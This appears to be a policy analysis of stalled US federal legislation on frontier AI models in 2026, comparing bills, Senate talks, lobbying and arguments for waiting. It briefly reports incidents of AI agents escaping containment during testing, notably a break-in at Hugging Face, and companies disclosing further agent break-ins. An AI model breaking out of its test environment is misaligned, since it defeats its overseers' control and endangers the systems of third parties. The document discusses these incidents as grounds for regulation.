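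In the meantime the Secretary could stop a model but would have few new ways to learn that it was dangerous. The government might have to rely on an outside tip again, as it did with Fable 5. Congress could fix much of this with little extra work by making the duty to report test results and incidents start at once, since companies already write most of these reports for California or the EU. The standards and the permanent evaluators could come later.

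### A model that passes a cyber threshold

The hypothetical model described earlier was six weeks from launch when testers found it could take over a company network. Suppose this ability crosses the hacking threshold and each bill is fully in force.

Under FRONTIER, an independent verifier would examine the model, but a bad result would not stop the launch by itself, because the bill sets no federal standard that the model must meet. The developer would follow its own safety framework. If it decided that its filters were good enough, it could launch on time unless the government stepped in, so a regulator too overworked to take up the case would in effect allow the release.

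Under MONITOR, the same verifier might reach the same conclusion, but the developer would have to wait for approval before launching. If approval took eight weeks, the launch would slip by two weeks. The officials might prefer that the developer release the model to vetted security teams first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and the developer would have little choice but to agree. If the regulator were overworked, the model would stay off the market even if its filters were excellent.

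SAFE would probably reveal the problem sooner, because government evaluators would have to test the model before the company's own staff could use it, possibly months before launch. The developer would then have time to strengthen its safeguards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release if they still fell short of the standards. This would suit a large company that uses its models internally for a long time, but a smaller company that releases a model soon after training would notice the wait more.

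If the same test came during SAFE's first 18 months, the outcome would depend on the emergency power. The Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The developer could argue that an unreleased model on a secure server poses no immediate danger. That argument would be weaker just before launch, and weaker still if the developer planned to publish the weights.

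A developer that lost would want to appeal quickly. Jacobs's office promises "due process", and federal courts can normally review whether an agency's final decision followed the law and gave reasons. Congress has exempted export controls from most such review, so an order under a new AI statute should be easier to challenge than the export-control letter that took Fable 5 off the market.

None of these outcomes would prevent a break-in during the test itself, like the one at Hugging Face. Evaluators inside the company might notice a badly isolated test, but a clear duty to contain models during testing would be more reliable.

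### The first FRONTIER Act

The first version of FRONTIER came from the House draft of June 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, says the draft was 269 pages long and that its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models seven weeks later, on 23 July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the lead sponsor, and Trahan was the leading Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, an unusually even split for a bill regulating AI companies.

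Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have the most duties. The bill already contained a strong emergency power. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, it would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even for use inside the company. The post was more critical of the provisions for the office that would implement the bill. That concern is fair, given that CAISI has struggled to keep a director.

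The bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban was narrower than the freeze in the June draft, but it made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and safety campaigners. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit requirement that same month, and the bill would have stopped other states from copying it.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted the bill to deal with such incidents more directly. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Subramanyam was asking for new wording on containment and for a committee session in September to amend the bill. In September, LegiScan still listed the bill as pending before the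 House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November. The new version gives state laws stronger protection, which may well be why Obernolte, the Republican who had led the bill, is no longer a sponsor. Trahan says the two are still talking.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate talks

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the first FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The bill is much simpler than FRONTIER, and its main requirement resembles one in California's vetoed SB 1047. In mid-September,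 Lieu was still asking colleagues to support it.

A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Solender (2026) reported on 15 September, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the two senators had pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up".

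Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was meanwhile working on a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. These talks were the most promising because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

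Thune was not sure the bill would advance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that the negotiators had not yet released it and that Cruz doubted they could get bipartisan agreement. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and in October she published her own framework.

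In September 2026, Congress had new reasons to pass AI legislation but little time to do it. Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, and companies were disclosing new break-ins by their agents. But the Senate was in recess until the 14th, and the elections were seven weeks after that. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

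Neither House Speaker Mike Johnson nor President Trump wanted a bill. Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over the companies. Two weeks later, they could cite the White House accord as an alternative to legislation.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce theirs. SAFE's sponsors have not introduced their bill yet, and will do so in the new Congress unless they manage it in the next few weeks. The change of Congress sets them back little, because none of the bills had got far.

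Committee disputes could delay the bills further. The bills in the last Congress gave the main role to three different departments, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy, which answer to different committees. Trahan prefers Commerce because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it". The three newest bills all give Commerce the main role, which removes one source of delay. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so a bill she considers too weak is unlikely to get through it.

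Some senators want a new committee as well. The Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee on AI in a letter to the party's leaders and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, responded by proposing a joint House and Senate committee. Van Hollen also wants compulsory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026). A new committee could build expertise that Congress lacks, but its members would first have to agree with the existing committees on who writes the bill.

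Schumer led an earlier attempt in 2023, when he was majority leader, and held much of the discussion behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, consider this a serious mistake. They may be right that open hearings would produce a better law. Such hearings would also put senators on record about bills that several of them have so far avoided discussing.

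Getting enough votes is the larger difficulty. In the Senate, supporters normally need 60 of 100 votes to end debate on a bill. Hickenlooper's letter says that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, in which case they would need at least four Republicans. They could change the rule with a simple majority, but Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, at least 11 Republicans would have to vote against the president.

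Some Republicans already support legislation. At least five House Republicans have sponsored FRONTIER, SAFE or the Kill Switch Act, and Moran has since argued that his party should offer voters safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. Thune, Cruz and Hawley were all working on bills in September. The obvious bargain would give Democrats strong federal standards and Republicans some power to override state laws. Negotiators were already discussing that combination in September, and Cantwell's objection was to overriding state laws in return for weak federal standards. Such a compromise would probably look more like the Senate draft than like any of the three newest bills.

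Trump might not veto every version. MONITOR would give his officials a firmer legal basis for decisions they already make, and SAFE would give Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick new powers. But a law would also bring standards, deadlines and judicial review, which the administration has so far preferred to avoid. Congress could attach AI rules to a bill he would be reluctant to reject, such as the annual defence bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

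Even if SAFE passed fairly quickly in its current form and Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, most of it would not take effect until 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends.

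## Explanations for the delay, and the evidence for each

Congress accounts for most of the delay. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and in June 2026 the Trump administration took Fable 5 off the market within hours. A good explanation has to cover both the lack of a federal law and the executive's speed. The usual explanations are competition with China, uncertain evidence, lobbying, weak public demand and slow institutions. Some people also think waiting was the right decision.

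### Competition with China

Trump cited America's lead over China when he called off the signing of his executive order in May. Some Democrats make the same argument. Representative Sam Liccardo of California writes in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century".

Three weeks after Trump cited China, the Commerce Department disabled a leading American model. Officials should have been most reluctant to take that step if this fear explained the delay. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that the department's order made some foreign governments doubt whether they could depend on American AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He added that no other country was close enough in data centres or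 chip production to make the administration hesitate.

A short review would also reduce the American lead by less than the argument implies. In January, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put China about six months behind. If every American model waited 30 days for a review, each release would come a month later. The lead would shrink from six months to five and stay there, as long as companies could train their next models in the meantime. It would shrink further if reviews stopped training or took longer each time.

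Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The assessment covers matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model. Chinese developers have nevertheless remained only months behind American ones.

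China, however, has few binding rules on dangerous capabilities. Its national emergency plan lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but the official guidance that discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control is not compulsory. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain safety frameworks, as part of the prevention and early warning phases of China's emergency system. A voluntary Chinese framework already uses "yellow lines" that trigger extra protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published its own safety framework, and neither had five of the other signatories.

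American rules on dangerous capabilities would go further than China's, so the worry that they would make the US less competitive has some basis. That worry also helps explain why the EU legislated first, since it had less of a lead to protect. But concern about competition is a better argument for a quick review than for having no law.

### Uncertain evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so people who favor acting early and people who favor waiting can both cite it.

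An invented example shows why the dilemma is hard. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the chance of a disaster that does $200 billion of damage. The rule is worth having if

r × p × H > C

where r is the share of the risk the rule removes, p the yearly chance of the disaster without it, H the damage and C the cost of the rule. The dividing line here is a p of 2 per cent. If p is really 5 per cent, waiting a year has an expected net cost of $3 billion. If p is 0.2 per cent, acting wastes $1.8 billion. Studies as inconclusive as the 2025 laboratory trial could not tell a government which figure was right.

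If the two figures are equally likely, imposing the rule now has an expected benefit of $0.6 billion. Learning the true figure first would raise that to $1.5 billion, because the government would then impose the rule only if it was needed. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.9 billion to learn the true figure. This makes uncertainty a reason to require testing and reporting, even if it doesn't yet justify restrictions.

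*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar argument without the numbers. It discusses politicians and scholars who want stronger evidence before governments act, including Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from highly capable AI. Another article, by seventeen researchers, says the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

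Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering it, since AI companies choose what to disclose. They compare demands for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research, and point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. Those ties justify some suspicion but do not show that the researchers' argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is imperfect because the evidence that smoking caused cancer was already strong by the mid-1960s, whereas the evidence that AI helps novices make weapons in a laboratory is still mixed.

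If uncertainty is the main reason a government delays, it can be expected to act first where the evidence is strongest and collect more where it is weak. The administration's June order fits the first part of that prediction, since it covers hacking, where Mythos Preview's results were fairly clear, and leaves out biology. But officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports, and Congress has not passed even a requirement to report test results.

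The evidence also became much stronger in the summer of 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before its August event on the subject (LawAI, 2026). Uncertainty therefore explains Newsom's 2024 veto better than it explains the lack of a federal law in December 2026.

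### Lobbying and election spending

Campaigners against money in politics blame the industry for the delay. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a few companies and investors are spending so much that they drown out the public. Much of the money goes to super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports their spending on the midterms.

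POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) adds up the lobbying spending in three AI companies' official disclosures. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's lobbying spending, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers a wider group of technology companies.

| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
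|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | January 2024 to September 2026 | About $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026 | POGO |
| Federal lobbying by the same three | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million, up 61% in a year | POGO |
| Federal lobbying by Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations | January to March 2026 | $20 million | Issue One |
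| Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| AI super PACs' spending on 68 congressional seats | 2026 election cycle | $79 million | Stan |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending on federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times). But these totals do not separate lobbying against rules from lobbying for them, and some of the companies favour more oversight.

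The election money was also divided. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

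The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office says that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by the industry super PAC Leading the Future won their primaries. Such figures can mislead, because super PACs often support candidates who are almost certain to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes backing likely winners as the cryptocurrency industry's strategy too.

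Close races are a better test. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost to a Democrat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the two industries' election money came from crypto, so these figures are weaker evidence about AI money alone.

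The money may have affected Congress even where it failed to win elections, because a senator may avoid supporting a bill for fear of becoming the next target, and election results would not show that. White thinks the crypto groups got much of their influence from this fear, and that the midterms have weakened the fear. The AI groups have presumably lost some influence too.

Personal access seems to have had a clearer effect than election spending. David Sacks apparently persuaded Trump to call off the May signing, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote most of the September accord. Companies also have information that officials lack. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which an industry gains control over regulators through the amount and complexity of the information it supplies. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American states' policy reports, found that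 industry had disproportionate influence on the committees that wrote the reports, and that the reports hardly considered slowing or refusing the use of AI.

The main problem with this explanation is that much of the industry also failed to get what it wanted. Industry money may help block bills, but it has not been enough to get Congress to override the states' AI laws, even though an override would have suited Leading the Future's donors very well. After the first attempt failed in 2025, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argued that another would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantive federal rules.

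### Weak public demand

Americans seem concerned about AI. POGO reported in October 2026 that AI and its data centres faced criticism from the public and from across the political spectrum. People's concerns included mass unemployment, environmental damage, rising electricity prices, learning loss, isolation and threats to human existence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "the American people are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation".

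Such criticism does not show how many people want the government to be able to block a model, or how many would change their vote over it. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) had warned against treating Bores's defeat as a sign that candidates would abandon AI safety. A poll could test whether AI changes votes by asking people to choose between two candidates who disagree only about AI.

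Voters did care about data centres. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent opposed building one in their area, mainly because of its effect on the environment and quality of life. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs were changing tactics by late October because of the bipartisan backlash.

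This makes it fairly plausible that demand for a law on dangerous models is weak. A data centre can raise a family's electricity bill, while a model that crosses a hacking threshold affects most people only if something goes badly wrong. A politician can respond to anger about AI by opposing a data centre, without taking a position on who should test models. But weak demand explains only why Congress felt little pressure, not why the members who wrote bills could not agree on one.

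### Slow institutions

The American Action Forum, a research group cited by POGO, counted at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, AI changes so quickly that a bill can be out of date before it leaves committee, and agencies often lack the staff and expertise to regulate the technology.

The disputes that stop these bills also arose in earlier debates over privacy law. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that both parties wanted some federal action on privacy but disagreed about issues including legal liability and whether to override state laws. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, and the same disagreements now divide supporters of an AI law.

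Even after a law passes, the details can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had not decided which incidents companies must report. In the EU, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

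A disaster can speed up lawmaking. A bill to strengthen American drug law had been before Congress since 1933. In autumn 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the following June President Roosevelt signed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling it. Congress did not require the FDA's explicit approval until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

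Some current AI proposals resemble the 1938 law. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, which is already a problem.

The drug comparison suggests that Congress may act after a disaster with many identifiable victims, but waiting for deaths would be a terrible way to make policy on biological weapons. The Hugging Face break-in drew attention within weeks, but it killed nobody. Researchers don't yet know how to turn such a warning into useful change, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes historical case studies to find out.

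Congress can also act quickly without a mass disaster. It passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, less than a year after senators first introduced the bill. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It addressed harm to identifiable victims and avoided the dispute over state AI laws. Slow procedure therefore explains some of the delay on frontier models, but the disagreement over who should make the rules seems more important.

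### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting think the delay has prevented bad laws. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues that many of the harms people could cause with AI, such as cyber theft, are already illegal. It wants governments to give police and regulators the resources to enforce those laws instead of passing new ones. California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports this argument, since it applies older laws to a developer. But the state could sue only after the break-in, and a criminal law doesn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release.

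Early rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than a startup. A hypothetical $10 million review would cost 2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.05 per cent for one earning $20 billion. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, says mandatory testing should not be so burdensome that it deters responsible competitors. The state laws reduce this problem by putting most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, but exempting small companies leaves a gap if one of them builds a dangerous model.

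Governments might also choose the wrong threshold. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research twice in five months, and few legislatures could correct a mistake that quickly. *Dark Speculation* (2025), an academic paper on risk analysis, examines what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the chance or severity of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a regulator who believed the yearly risk was 5 per cent when it was really 0.2 per cent would impose a rule that cost ten times as much as the harm it prevented.

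The International Center for Law & Economics emphasises the "option value" of waiting for better information before imposing costs that governments cannot reverse. This is a good argument when the danger is reversible, but a developer cannot recall published model weights, so waiting can also remove options. Casper and colleagues add that a record without disasters can be falsely reassuring. They give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

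Licensing also has legal problems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies aviation, drug and nuclear regulation as possible models but warns of challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. Congress has good reason to draft a licensing law carefully, but it could require reports or secure testing before resolving every question about licensing.

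Many opponents of licensing support some government involvement. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation prefers testing in which CAISI works with the companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published some of the strongest objections to pre-approval. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) expects pre-approval to let companies influence their regulator, let politicians punish companies they dislike, and create legal uncertainty for developers. But Londoño thinks the administration's informal restrictions may be worse, because a formal system would at least provide public reasons and appeals.

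Londoño therefore wants Congress to pass a law that sets clear limits on the executive. A later Cato article, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), says a federal law is worthwhile only if it overrides state rules. Another, *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026), would limit new rules to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back development. After the midterms, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) suggested that the threat of a presidential veto could produce a lighter law than many Democrats want.

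The case for waiting was strongest in 2023 and 2024, when models were less capable and nobody had much experience with thresholds. It is still a reasonable argument against fixing a detailed technical threshold in law. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to report incidents and contain their tests, since those duties do not depend on knowing exactly when a model becomes dangerous. By the summer of 2026, waiting also had a new drawback, because the executive was already restricting models without the standards and appeals that a law could provide.
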